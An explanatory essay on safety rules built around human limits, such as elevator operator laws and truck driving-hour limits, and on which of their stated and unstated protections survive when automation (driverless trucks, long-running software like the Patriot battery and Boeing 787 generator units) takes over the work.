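# Safety Rules Built on Human Limits, and What Happens to Them Under Automation

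## What it means for a safety rule to rest on a human limit

Many safety rules exist because of some weakness in the people who do the work. Truck drivers may drive only so many hours because tired drivers crash. Pilots must pass exams because nobody can tell by looking whether a stranger can land a plane. When software takes over a job, the weakness may go away, and the rule then looks pointless or stops applying. But the rule may also have protected people in ways that its writers never recorded, and those protections can disappear with it.

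Elevators went through this in the middle of the twentieth century, and they are a convenient place to fix some terms.

### The elevator operator

A 1955 Minnesota law, now the section on *Elevator Operators* in the Minnesota Statutes (2014), requires the owner of a building with an elevator to designate a competent person to run it, and nobody else may operate the car. New York City's *Equipment Operation* article has a similar but more detailed rule, which requires the operator to be at least eighteen, free from serious physical or mental defects, and properly instructed. If the city's commissioner finds an operator incompetent, the owner must take that person off the elevator.

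The *human premise* of a rule is the fact about people that the rule assumes. Here it is that an untrained or careless person at the controls will sooner or later hurt somebody. The *stated function* is the risk the rule officially exists to reduce, in this case accidents from bad handling. An *unstated function* is a protection the rule also provides but that neither its text nor the official reasons mention. For example, the elevator operator was a responsible adult who spent all day in a small closed room with strangers. The operator could call for help when the car stuck, bring it down in a fire, and perhaps deter an attacker, but the Minnesota and New York provisions mention none of these protections.

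A *replacement constraint* is a new requirement on an automated system that targets a risk the old rule controlled. California has several for elevators. In *Emergency and Signal Devices*, the California Department of Industrial Relations requires most new cars that ever run without an operator to have either a telephone to an exchange with 24-hour service, or a loud bell and a means of two-way conversation. If the building's power fails, emergency power must take over within ten seconds and keep two-way conversation possible for four hours. The substitution is clearest in the fire provisions. If only an attendant can run the car, the building must have a light and a sound to alert the attendant to return to the designated floor. An automatic car must return there without anyone's help and then keep its doors open.

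New York requires mirrors to help make up for the absence of an elevator operator. Under the state law *Mirrors in connection with self-service elevators*, every self-service elevator in an apartment house must have a mirror that shows people, before they step in, whether anyone is already inside. The law does not mention operators, but New York City's *Installation of Viewing Mirrors in Self-Service Elevators* appears in a chapter on "security items", so the mirrors are fairly clearly meant to protect passengers from other people.

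It is less clear whether operators had kept crime down. *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a news report on the site Realtime 1960s, gives a union president's count of 10,000 operators in New York, down from 35,000 in 1950. Some young women refused to board empty cars and waited for a crowd, and some newer buildings had put cameras in the cars for the doorman to watch. But the police had no figures showing that crime had risen since automatic elevators became popular. The women's reluctance and the cameras are decent evidence that passengers missed the operator, but only weak evidence that the operator had made them safer. Reassuring passengers may have been a separate function of the job. *The Same as It Was*, from Elevator World, gives passenger comfort as one reason operators stayed on as the cars became more automatic.

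### Five human limits

Elevator operators had to be competent because a building's owner could not take competence for granted. Other rules start from other weaknesses. Five of them account for most of the rules that matter here:

- People tire. Limits on driving hours take truck drivers off the road before exhaustion makes them dangerous.
- Attention fades, even in people who are well rested. US railroad regulations on automatic train control, which Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe in *Humans in the Loop*, require designers to keep the human operator involved and aware of the situation.
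- One person can do only so much careful work. US laboratory rules cap the number of cervical-smear slides that one technologist may examine in a day.
- People make mistakes and give in to temptation. The US military does not let anyone work alone on a nuclear weapon, so that a second person can notice a wrong act.
- Competence is unproven until somebody tests it. In New York City, operators of amusement rides need a certificate of competence from the commissioner.

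These cases fit a more general account of how rules become obsolete. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) reviewed 62 works in which legal scholars had called a rule obsolete. Salvador argues that lawmakers build rules on assumptions about how people and institutions behave, and that a rule becomes obsolete when change makes those assumptions false and the rule less likely to do more good than harm. This can happen in four ways. People may stop obeying the rule, or obeying it may stop producing the intended result. The rule's purpose may expire, as when blood and DNA tests removed the need for an 1872 Californian presumption that a husband was the father of his wife's child. Or the rule may begin to do harm. For example, landowners once owned the air above their land "up to the heavens", which would have made air travel unlawful if American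 courts had not dropped the doctrine.

A human premise is one such assumption. Unlike most, it can suddenly become false for one truck or laboratory when a machine takes over the work, while remaining true wherever people still do that work.

### Three things that can happen when a machine takes over

Sometimes the rule's own wording exempts automated equipment. Minnesota's operator law covers every "passenger or freight elevator", but *Definitions; Elevators*, also in the Minnesota Statutes, excludes from that term any automatic elevator that complies with the state's safety rules for construction and installation. An automatic elevator that doesn't comply therefore still needs an operator. New York City's section exempts automatic elevators outright, so any conditions on them have to come from elsewhere in the code.

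Both exceptions explicitly mention automatic elevators. A rule can also miss a new arrangement because its terms are narrow. Salvador describes an American case in which the Secret Service seized a computer and read and deleted the e-mails stored on it. The court held that the wiretapping laws did not protect the e-mails, because the wording of the statute suggested that Congress did not mean the ban on interception to cover messages in electronic storage. In Salvador's view, these laws were too narrow to achieve their goal of protecting private communications once people used e-mail. A safety rule addressed to "the driver" or "the technologist" may likewise fail to cover a machine that does the same work, even though the danger remains.

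In other cases the rule blocks the machine because only a person can comply. Salvador borrows the legal scholar Kayleen Manwaring's example of a New York law that required drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel. A self-driving car has no hands, so it cannot comply however well it steers. A rule requiring drivers to set out warning triangles raises the same problem for a truck with nobody aboard.

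Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, an essay published in August by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that such barriers will decide how far AI changes the economy. A federal court in North Carolina, for instance, upheld a restriction on drone operators on the ground that their maps and models amounted to unlicensed surveying. Rinehart sorts the ways in which law requires a human under five headings:

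- Who may act. Around a fifth of jobs need a licence or other formal certification, which a machine cannot obtain for itself.
- Whether humans must be involved. US freight trains must carry two crew members, while some European countries have gone to one.
- Who decides. Software may summarise the evidence, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis.
- Who controls the machine. Airliners need a pilot and a copilot even when automation does most of the flying.
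- Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers must certify regulatory filings, and broker-dealers must supervise their trading algorithms.

The headings are more useful for finding rules than for judging them, because they record where the law requires a person but not what danger that person prevents. Rhode Island, one of Rinehart's examples, requires grocery stores to have one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts, which may have little to do with safety. In another of his examples, two people in a locomotive may be there to catch each other's errors, to deal with a breakdown, or to preserve a second job, and these reasons would call for quite different replacements.

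Finally, everyone may obey the rule in form without it having any effect. A person signs, or sits in the seat, but changes nothing. Crootof and colleagues mention the motor-vehicle clerk who can only answer every complaint by saying that the computer will not allow it. They suspect that many of the people the law has placed in automated processes are there mainly to show that somebody has done something.

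It is hard to tell how much a reviewer adds without measuring it. Michigan once let a computer system accuse people of unemployment fraud, send questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and start taking tax refunds and wages from those who did not reply. An audit later found that 93 percent of these automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a human had reviewed. The reviewers may well have helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, all the wrong accusations that a person had reviewed would have met a rule that required only "human review".

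Token compliance can also do damage. A person who is present but powerless may become what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame that belongs to the people who designed or bought the system. The organisation then has less reason to fix the system.

### What a person may be there for

The most useful part of *Humans in the Loop* for present purposes is its catalogue of nine roles that a regulator might want a human to play in an automated process. Few statutes name the role they have in mind, so the catalogue doubles as a checklist of unstated functions:

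- Corrective: the person catches errors, counters bias, or adapts a result to the case, as when a doctor knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions.
- Resilience: the person takes over, or shuts everything down, when the system fails.
- Justificatory: the person gives reasons for a decision, so that those whom it affects can accept or contest it.
- Dignitary: the person's involvement shows respect for somebody whom the process would otherwise treat as data.
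- Accountability: there is someone to hold liable or to blame.
- Stand-in: the person is proof that the authorities have taken some precaution, whether or not it works.
- Friction: the person slows the process down. A regulator could tame high-frequency trading by requiring human approval of each trade.
- "Warm body": the person keeps a job.
- Interface: the person helps others to deal with the system.

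The elevator operator filled many of these roles at once. Operators provided resilience in a fire and served as the elevator's interface on an ordinary day, and an owner or commissioner could hold them to account. The telephone and the automatic return to the ground floor replaced part of the resilience role. Nothing replaced the lost jobs, and the Empire State Building expected to recover the $2 million cost of its automatic elevators within five years by dismissing 65 operators.

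Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say which role they intend a human to play, because the roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision needs to know how the machine reached it, but doesn't need power over it. A liability sponge only needs to be present. They also warn that professions tend to present protecting jobs as correcting errors. Once that happens, nobody considers the obvious alternative of requiring the machine to make fewer errors.

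The catalogue is meant to be illustrative, and it concerns people who take part in a particular decision. As a checklist, it has one large gap because it omits protections that came from people's absence. For example, a truck stands still when its driver has run out of hours, and no role on the list covers that.

### A maxim and a fence

Lawyers have long had a principle for rules whose reasons no longer apply. A Maine court credited the Latin version, *cessante ratione legis cessat et ipsa lex*, to the English jurist Edward Coke. California included the principle in its Civil Code, and Adams Stirling's *Maxims of Jurisprudence* gives it as "When the reason of a rule ceases, so should the rule itself."

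The Maine case *Perry v. Inhabitants of Town of Lincolnville*, reproduced on Justia, shows the maxim applied well. An old rule required taxpayers to bring their lists of property to the assessors in person. The court explained that many communities had once had no mail and only poor roads, so assessors could hardly question a taxpayer or take an oath any other way. By 1950 that reason no longer held, and the court abandoned the rule after considering what the visit was for, including the questioning.

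The maxim itself does not require that care, because it refers to "the reason", as if each rule had only one. In *Flores-Haro v. Slade* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon illustrated it with a reduced speed limit near a building that is no longer a school. But suppose elderly residents had come to rely on the slow traffic to cross the road. They would still need it after the school closed. The maxim also has limited force, because under the neighbouring section of the California code, such maxims help courts to apply the other provisions and do not qualify them. Another neighbouring section, which deserves more attention than it receives, holds that where the reason is the same, the rule should be the same. That is roughly the argument for a replacement constraint whenever a risk remains after the worker is gone.

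In *The Thing*, G.K. Chesterton imagines a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use in it. A wiser reformer refuses permission until the first can explain what use it has. The popular version of the saying is about why somebody put the fence up. *Taking a Fence Down*, from the Society of G.K. Chesterton, traces that version to a 1945 notebook of John F. Kennedy's. The difference matters because the reason for building a fence is its stated function, and a person could know that perfectly and still not know who has been sheltering behind it since.

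Chesterton's test does not tell a reformer what to do once the fence's use is known. Econlib's *Misusing Chesterton's Fence* points out that the test is no argument for presuming that existing institutions are valid. The test also assumes that someone proposes removing the fence, which gives others a chance to object. Under automation, a rule may stop applying without anyone proposing to remove it. Minnesota's operator rule stayed in the statutes while buildings installed elevators to which it did not apply.

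Salvador adds a difficulty that neither the maxim nor the fence resolves: people dispute what a rule is for, and official statements of purpose are often vague. The legislative record may therefore settle less than one would hope, and finding the unstated functions usually means looking at how the work went while people did it. For any rule written with human workers in mind, there are four things to ask:

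1. Which risk did the rule officially control?
2. Which human premise did it take for granted, and is that premise false of the machine?
3. What else did the rule do, for the worker, the public, or anyone who had to deal with the consequences?
4. Does each of those risks survive when a machine does the work?

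## Driving-hour limits and what they did besides preventing fatigue

When a truck driver reaches the limit on driving hours and stops for the night, the truck usually stops too. American trucking has worked under these limits since the 1930s, and other protections may have come to depend on the truck stopping. Exempting driverless trucks because software doesn't get tired could therefore weaken those protections.

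### The current limits

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, applies five main limits to people who drive freight trucks between states:

- Driving time: at most 11 hours after a full rest.
- Duty window: all driving must fall within 14 consecutive hours of coming on duty. A driver who spends three of them waiting at a loading dock does not normally get them back.
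- Break: after 8 hours of driving, at least 30 minutes of something else.
- Weekly total: no driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 hours in 8 days if the company operates every day. Taking 34 consecutive hours off resets the count.
- Rest: 10 consecutive hours off duty before the next driving day, with some freedom to split them in a truck that has a bunk.

The clocks start when the driver comes on duty, not at midnight. They restrict only driving, so a driver whose 14 hours have run out may still unload the truck.

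Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission power over drivers' hours in the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. By 1938 the commission had settled on 10 hours of driving and 8 of rest, and versions of that rule lasted until 2003. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration then allowed an eleventh hour of driving, but lengthened the rest to 10 hours and stopped drivers from extending their workday by taking breaks. The agency is now loosening the limits again. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) describes two trials planned for 2027. One would let drivers pause the 14-hour clock, and the other would allow longer split rests.

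The stated purpose of driving-hour limits is to control fatigue. In a May 2026 letter to Congress, the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of the officials who inspect trucks in North America, opposed exemptions for particular kinds of freight on the grounds that a truck's cargo makes no difference to how tired its driver is. Federal law also requires the regulator to make sure that driving a truck doesn't damage drivers' health, so protecting their health is a second stated purpose. In *Public Citizen v. FMCSA* (2004), a federal appeals court threw out the 2003 limits because the regulator had failed to consider drivers' health.

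### How drivers become tired

Sleep researchers usually distinguish two processes. The need for sleep builds up with every hour awake and falls during sleep. The body clock also lowers alertness in the small hours, and to a lesser extent in mid-afternoon, even in someone who has slept well. The two effects add up, so a driver who has been awake since the previous morning is in most danger just before dawn. Doing one monotonous task for hours reduces alertness further, though a break helps with that part.

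Dawson and Reid kept 40 people awake and tested their hand-eye coordination, then tested them again after drinking (*Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment*, 1997). After 17 hours awake, the participants performed about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, above the 0.04 percent limit for American truck drivers. A driver who gets up two hours before work and drives to the end of the 14-hour window has been awake for 16 hours.

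The effects of lost sleep also accumulate. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, restricted healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for two weeks. Those on six hours or less became as impaired as people who had gone without sleep for up to two nights, and were largely unaware of it. This is a good reason to have a fixed limit instead of asking drivers to stop when they feel tired.

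The federal limits address these causes of fatigue only partly. The 10 hours off give drivers time to sleep but don't ensure that they do. The duty window limits time awake, and the break and the 11-hour limit address monotony. No current rule bars driving at four in the morning. A 2011 rule required the long weekly rest to include two nights, but Congress suspended that requirement in 2014.

### How much risk the extra hours add

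Researchers broadly agree that risk rises with hours at the wheel, but they get very different answers about how much.

Jones and Stein (1987), in *Effect of Driver Hours of Service on Tractor-Trailer Crash Involvement*, compared trucks that had crashed in Washington State with trucks passing the same spot at the same time of day a week later. Drivers who had driven for more than eight hours had almost twice the crash risk of those who had driven less. Matching by time of day matters because a tenth hour of driving often falls at night, and in a simple comparison the effects of darkness and the body clock would look like effects of the long shift.

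*Modeling the Safety of Truck Driver Service Hours* (Lin, Jovanis and Yang, 1993) gives a second estimate, based on the records of a large freight company that ran regular services between its terminals. It found that the first four hours of driving were the safest. Compared with those hours, risk was about 65 percent higher from then until the seventh hour, about 80 percent higher in the eighth and about 150 percent higher in the ninth.

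Blanco and colleagues (2011) found a much weaker effect. They put cameras and sensors in the trucks of about a hundred working drivers and counted "safety-critical events", which include crashes but are mostly near misses, sudden manoeuvres and drifting out of lane. The event rate rose only modestly with hours of driving and work, and breaks could offset the rise, according to FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2025), a notice proposing to test a pause in the duty window.

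The studies measure different things, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Drifting out of lane may not predict fatal crashes very well. A driver who agrees to cameras in the cab may drive more carefully, and drivers who break the limits may lie about their hours after a crash. Few trucks are in their eleventh hour at any moment, so estimates for that hour are especially uncertain. In 2007 the appeals court threw out the 11-hour limit because FMCSA had not properly explained how it estimated the effect of long driving. The agency brought the limit back. In 2011 it considered returning to 10 hours but decided the evidence was not strong enough.

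This dispute matters less for driverless trucks. Whether the last few hours of driving add a little risk or double it, that risk goes away when nobody is driving. But most of the crash risk never came from fatigue. In the *Large Truck Crash Causation Study*, federal investigators examined nearly a thousand serious crashes from 2001 to 2003 and recorded fatigue in 13 percent of the truck drivers and brake problems in 29 percent of the trucks. The study recorded which factors were present without deciding whether each had contributed, so the figures don't show that brakes cause twice as many crashes as fatigue, but they do show that a lot can still go wrong without a driver.

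### Regular stops and the person who looks at the truck

Before setting off, a driver must be satisfied that the truck is in safe condition, and at the end of the day must report any defects. The driver must also check most loads within the first 50 miles, and again after every 3 hours or 150 miles or at any change of duty status, whichever comes first.

These duties come from other parts of the federal regulations, but the hours limits determine how often the main check happens. Nobody may drive for more than 11 hours without a long rest, and anyone who takes over the wheel must also be satisfied with the truck's condition. A truck therefore cannot legally be driven for more than 11 hours without somebody checking it. This is an unstated function in the strict sense, because it follows from the two rules together and is written in neither.

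There is good evidence that equipment defects raise crash risk. In a second study based on roadside comparisons in Washington State, *Defective Equipment and Tractor-Trailer Crash Involvement* (1989), Jones and Stein found that trucks with brake defects had about one and a half times the crash risk of trucks without them. Teoh, Carter and colleagues (2017), in *Crash Risk Factors for Interstate Large Trucks in North Carolina*, found that brake defects bad enough for an inspector to order the truck off the road tripled the risk.

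It is much less clear that drivers find these defects. In 2014, when FMCSA stopped requiring drivers to file a report on days when they found nothing wrong, it estimated that about 95 percent of reports had been of that kind. Yet in the large roadside inspection campaigns that CVSA's members run each year, officers typically order around a fifth of the trucks they fully inspect off the road. Officers don't pick trucks at random, and some defects develop during the day, but many of those trucks must have set out with a defect that the driver had missed or chosen to drive with. No study seems to have measured how many defects are found because of the hours limits. The limits do have this function in law, but its safety value is probably modest.

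### What happens when a truck runs for 20 hours

The limits also cap how far a truck with one driver can go in a day. Because they apply to people rather than trucks, two drivers who take turns, one sleeping in the bunk while the other drives, can legally keep a truck moving for over 20 hours a day. The cost of the second driver kept most trucks from running that long.

Without drivers, that cost disappears. Clark (2026), in *What fleets should know about autonomous trucking*, lists greater use of each truck among the expected savings and expects driverless trucks to need new maintenance practices. The effect is hardly visible yet on shorter routes. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Kodiak plans to remove the safety observer on its Dallas–Houston route by the end of 2026. The cities are about 240 miles apart, so a human driver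 can make the round trip in one shift, but a driverless truck can keep working afterwards.

Suppose that three trucks average 55 miles an hour and run every day of the year. The first has one driver and runs 11 hours a day, the second has two drivers and runs 20, and the third is driverless and also runs 20. (The weekly limit would keep a real lone driver's average below 11 hours, which would widen the gap between the first truck and the others.) Suppose also that a set of tyres lasts 120,000 miles, brake linings last 300,000, and somebody checks the driverless truck once a day. The tyre and brake lifetimes are round figures for illustration, and real ones vary a lot with load and terrain.

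| | One driver, 11 hours | Two drivers, 20 hours | Driverless, 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per day | 605 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Days until the tyres wear out | 198 | 109 | 109 |
| Days until the brake linings wear out | 496 | 273 | 273 |
| Checks per 1,000 miles | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Miles per year | 221,000 | 402,000 | 402,000 |

The two-driver truck wears out as fast as the driverless one but gets twice as many checks, because each driver does one. With one check a day, the driverless truck gets roughly half as many checks per mile as a truck with a single driver. To match the single driver's rate, it would need a check every 605 miles, or once every 11 hours of running.

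The last row shows a similar problem with rules that set intervals in months. Federal regulations require a thorough inspection of every truck at least once every 12 months. On these assumptions, the first truck uses up about three-quarters of a set of brake linings between annual inspections, while a 20-hour truck uses up more than a full set. A sensible company would replace the linings long before the inspection was due. But the annual inspection protects the public less when trucks run for more of the day, even if the rule stays the same.

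Covering more miles does not in itself make a driverless truck more dangerous. If its crash rate per mile is the same as the first truck's, it has 82 percent more crashes a day, but it also carries 82 percent more freight, so other trucks can stay parked. Capping each truck's daily miles would then reduce the company's profit but not the total number of crashes. The cap is useful only against dangers that grow with uninterrupted running, such as uninspected worn parts or software faults that build up over time. For wear, a limit on the miles between checks would address the danger more directly than a limit on hours.

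### Protection from employers and customers

Most long-haul companies pay drivers by the mile, and federal overtime law exempts drivers who come under these safety rules. For many of them, the weekly limit of 60 or 70 hours is therefore the closest thing to a federal cap on their working week. The limit also gives drivers who have run out of legal hours a reason to refuse a load that is harder for a dispatcher to dispute than tiredness.

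The 14-hour limit also gives warehouses a reason not to keep drivers waiting, as became clear when FMCSA tried to relax it. In 2019 the agency proposed letting drivers stop the 14-hour clock once a day for up to three hours, so that they could rest or wait out heavy traffic. Many commenters expected trucking companies and their customers to push drivers into using the pause for other purposes. Normally, a warehouse that keeps a truck waiting for three hours uses up part of the driver's legal day, which gives everyone involved a reason to hurry. With a pause, the warehouse would lose that reason, and the driver would finish three hours later. FMCSA still thought the pause would be safe, but left it out of the final rule in 2020.

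The 2025 proposal revives the idea as an experiment with about 256 drivers. Each would work for one month under the ordinary rules and three months with the pause, wearing a sleep tracker and taking a three-minute reaction test every day. The agency also says it will watch for companies or customers who misuse the pause, so it now recognizes that the duty window may protect drivers from pressure. The process worked as it should here, because an official proposal to change the rule gave the people it protected a chance to object.

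The limits may not protect drivers very well. Chen, Sieber and colleagues (2015) interviewed 1,265 drivers at truck stops in 2010 for the *NIOSH National Survey of Long-Haul Truck Drivers*. About 37 percent admitted breaking the hours rules sometimes or often, and roughly a quarter often kept driving despite fatigue, bad weather or heavy traffic because they had a delivery to make. Since 2016 a separate federal rule has prohibited companies and their customers from coercing drivers into violations, which suggests that the limits were not enough. They seem to have given drivers a useful argument for refusing to keep driving, but little else.

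A driverless truck has no driver to pressure, so this risk disappears from the cab. It may reappear for anyone else who can delay a truck, such as the employee who inspects it in the yard or a remote assistant. Remote assistants' working hours also raise separate questions.

### A log that investigators can read

A limit on driving hours cannot be enforced without a record of them. Drivers once kept the record on paper, and so many falsified it that they called their logbooks "comic books". Since December 2017, most have had to use an electronic device connected to the engine, which records when the truck moves, where it is and how far it has gone. The trucking company must keep the records for six months, and a police officer can ask to see them at the roadside.

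The log can help a great deal after a crash, but it doesn't show how long the driver has been awake. In June 2014 a Walmart truck ran into a limousine van in New Jersey, killing the comedian James McNair and badly injuring another comedian, Tracy Morgan. The work record alone would have made the truck driver look compliant, because about thirteen and a half hours on duty was legal. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been awake for 28 hours, having travelled overnight from Georgia to start work in Delaware.

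Evidence that logs prevent crashes is thin. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, found that drivers broke the hours limits less often after electronic logs became compulsory, but crashes did not fall and inspectors recorded more unsafe driving, including speeding. Perhaps drivers who could no longer falsify their hours hurried instead. Teoh and colleagues, by contrast, found almost five times the crash risk among drivers working under a short-trip exemption, who need not keep the standard log. But those drivers may also work for different kinds of companies and drive older trucks, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

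A driverless truck records far more than any logbook, so the data will usually exist, but companies might no longer have to keep some of it in a standard form and show it to an officer at routine inspections. *The BUILD America 250 Act*, by the law firm Sidley, describes a federal order that already requires companies to report most crashes involving automated vehicles. Those reports come only after a crash, whereas inspectors used logs to find companies that were neglecting safety before anyone was hurt. The equivalent for a driverless truck would be a routine record of its running hours, miles, inspections and repairs.

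### Where the law stands

Driverless trucks can avoid the hours limits even if the limits are never repealed. FMCSA decided in 2018 that its regulations do not require a human driver, and a truck without one has no driver whose hours can be limited. *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (Office of Rep. Vince Fong, 2026) reports that 35 states allow some testing or use of autonomous trucks.

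Fong, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) in July 2025 to put the exemption into law. The bill would require the Department of Transportation to clarify, by September 30, 2027, that rules which reasonably apply only to a human driver do not apply to a truck driving itself with nobody aboard. It names the rules on hours, drug testing, electronic logs, commercial licences and physical fitness, but not the inspection rules.

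A less conspicuous clause, which may matter more, forbids any regulation that "unduly burdens" companies operating driverless trucks or discriminates against such trucks. A daily mileage cap that applied only to driverless trucks would invite a lawsuit under that clause. A rule requiring somebody to check every truck at least every 600 miles or so would be much easier to defend, since it would apply equally to all trucks and most human drivers already meet it.

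In May 2026 the House transportation committee approved a broader bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, by 62 votes to 2. Fong's office announced that it contained his exemptions from the hours and drug-testing rules. The committee's official summary, *ANS BUILD America 250 Section by Section*, mentions no such exemptions, but describes a committee of outside experts that would advise on how the federal trucking regulations, including those on hours, should apply to driverless trucks. The summary is probably more reliable, because Fong's announcement largely repeats the contents of the earlier bill.

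The broader bill would preserve more of the old protections. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain that the department could not exempt driverless trucks from applicable inspection requirements. (Despite the title, the bill had passed only in committee.) Time a person spends monitoring such a truck would count as driving time, and the expert committee would advise on record-keeping and on inspections designed for these trucks. Manufacturers would have to argue, with evidence, that each truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Sidley adds that the manufacturer of a fully driverless truck would normally take over the driver's duties for real-time operation. Checking a parked truck's tyres is not real-time operation, so that duty would presumably stay with the trucking company.

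None of this is law, and it is unlikely to become law in this Congress. *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) reported on November 6 that the full House had never debated the bill and had fewer than 20 working days left. The likely next chairman of the committee wants to use the bill as a starting point in 2027. Congress has extended existing transport programmes to December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*).

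FMCSA is also writing its own rule, which could change the requirements on licences, drug testing, driving, and inspection and repair. The federal agenda listed the proposal for August 2026. *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that it had not appeared when the Department of Transportation released its national strategy for automated vehicles on September 3. The strategy sets priorities up to 2030 but changes no regulations and gives no new date for the proposal. The department was still working on the regulations in late October, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

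### Enhanced inspections

The most developed replacement constraint so far is an enhanced inspection for driverless trucks, which CVSA, the inspectors' organization, introduced in 2022. An employee of the trucking company takes a 40-hour course and passes an exam, then inspects the truck before it leaves and again at set intervals on a long trip. The truck may not set out with any defect that the procedure covers. On the road it transmits its inspection status to officers, who can usually let it pass without stopping it but can still pull it over if they see an immediate danger.

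This could well be better than a driver's quick look in the dark. Suppose checks are L miles apart and each catches a given defect with probability p. A defect that appears at a random moment lasts on average L/2 miles until the next check, plus another L miles for every check that misses it. The expected distance driven with the defect is therefore L(1/p − 1/2). A driver who checks every 605 miles and catches half of all defects will drive an average of about 908 miles with each one. If the driverless truck is inspected every 1,100 miles, its inspector needs to catch about 76 percent of defects to do as well. Catching 90 percent would reduce the average distance to 672 miles. The formula underestimates the distance in both cases, because someone who misses a defect once will probably miss it again. Still, it suggests that training can make up for fewer inspections, provided the intervals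 don't grow much longer.

Inspections are scheduled by trip and by time, so a truck that runs for more of the day gets fewer of them per mile. With no driver aboard, nobody can tighten a strap that works loose 100 miles into the trip or smell an overheating brake, and the company would have to add sensors to detect these problems. A mechanical inspection also reveals little about how well the software drives, which needs separate tests.

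The scheme also relies heavily on the company. Lockridge's magazine reported in September 2026 that Kodiak and PrePass, whose service lets trucks skip weigh stations, had connected driverless trucks to roadside enforcement. Officers will be able to verify the enhanced inspection data and decide whether a truck may bypass the inspection site. This is reasonable if the inspection was good, but the data come from an employee of the company, which loses money when the truck stands still. Inspectors from outside the company will seldom examine a truck that regularly bypasses inspection sites. The employee may face the same pressure the driver once did, and the federal driving-hour limits do not cover yard inspectors.

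## Faults that build up when machines run without a break

Some software works worse the longer it runs and recovers after a restart. Such faults have more time to build up in a driverless truck that runs 20 hours a day than in a truck that stops with its driver every night. They have little in common with human tiredness, and they vary so much that a time limit that suits one machine may not help another.

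### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot anti-missile battery protecting the nearby air base never fired. Congress asked the General Accounting Office to find out why, and the office's report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traced the failure to the clock in the battery's computer, which had been running for over 100 hours.

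Once the radar has picked up a missile, the computer predicts where it will be next and looks only there, in an area called the range gate. The prediction depends on the time. The clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But one tenth has no exact value in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer had to cut the number off after 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was too small by one part in 2^20, or about a ten-thousandth of one percent. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was 360,000 ÷ 2^20 ≈ 0.343 seconds. GAO worked out how far this moved the range gate:

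| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot lost track of a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which happened after about 20 hours.

This error should have been harmless, because the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses to track a missile, and the errors almost cancel if both readings are slow by the same proportion. Skeel found that they didn't cancel because the program converted the two times differently. When programmers adapted the twenty-year-old code to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion, but put it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer ended up comparing an accurate time with a slightly slow one, so the difference contained all the error that had built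 up since the clock last started.

Restarting the system takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets its clock to zero. If the crew had done this at any time in the previous 20 hours, the radar would have searched the right place. The Patriot might still have missed, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether it could hit Scuds at all.

The Army had designed the Patriot for use against Soviet aircraft in Europe, where each battery would stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. Moving a battery presumably meant switching it off, which would also have reset its clock. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place, so they lost that protection without anyone deciding to give it up.

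Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli recordings that showed the range gate shifting by 20 percent after 8 hours. American commanders had declined to attach recorders to their own batteries because they feared causing a shutdown. At that rate, the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, but Army officials didn't calculate this. They corrected the software, and on February 21 they warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a number, because they assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for that long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

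### Rest rules for aircraft

The Boeing 787 had a fault that would have given no warning. Each of its generator control units contained a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power. The unit would then go into a failsafe mode, and its generator would stop supplying power. The regulator's order in the Federal Register (2015) does not give the counter's format, but it was probably a signed 32-bit integer that went up by one every hundredth of a second. Such a counter reaches its limit of 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647, after about 21,474,836 seconds, or 248.55 days.

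The aircraft has four main units, one for each generator on the engines, so it can normally cope with losing one. But if all four start at the same time, they will overflow at the same time, and the aircraft would then lose all its alternating current, even in flight. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which supposedly separate safeguards fail at once from a shared cause.

Boeing found the fault in laboratory tests. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power of every 787 at least once every 120 days. Each power-down took an hour of work and cost about $85. The interval also allowed for one missed power-down, since the aircraft would have been on for only 240 days when the next was due.

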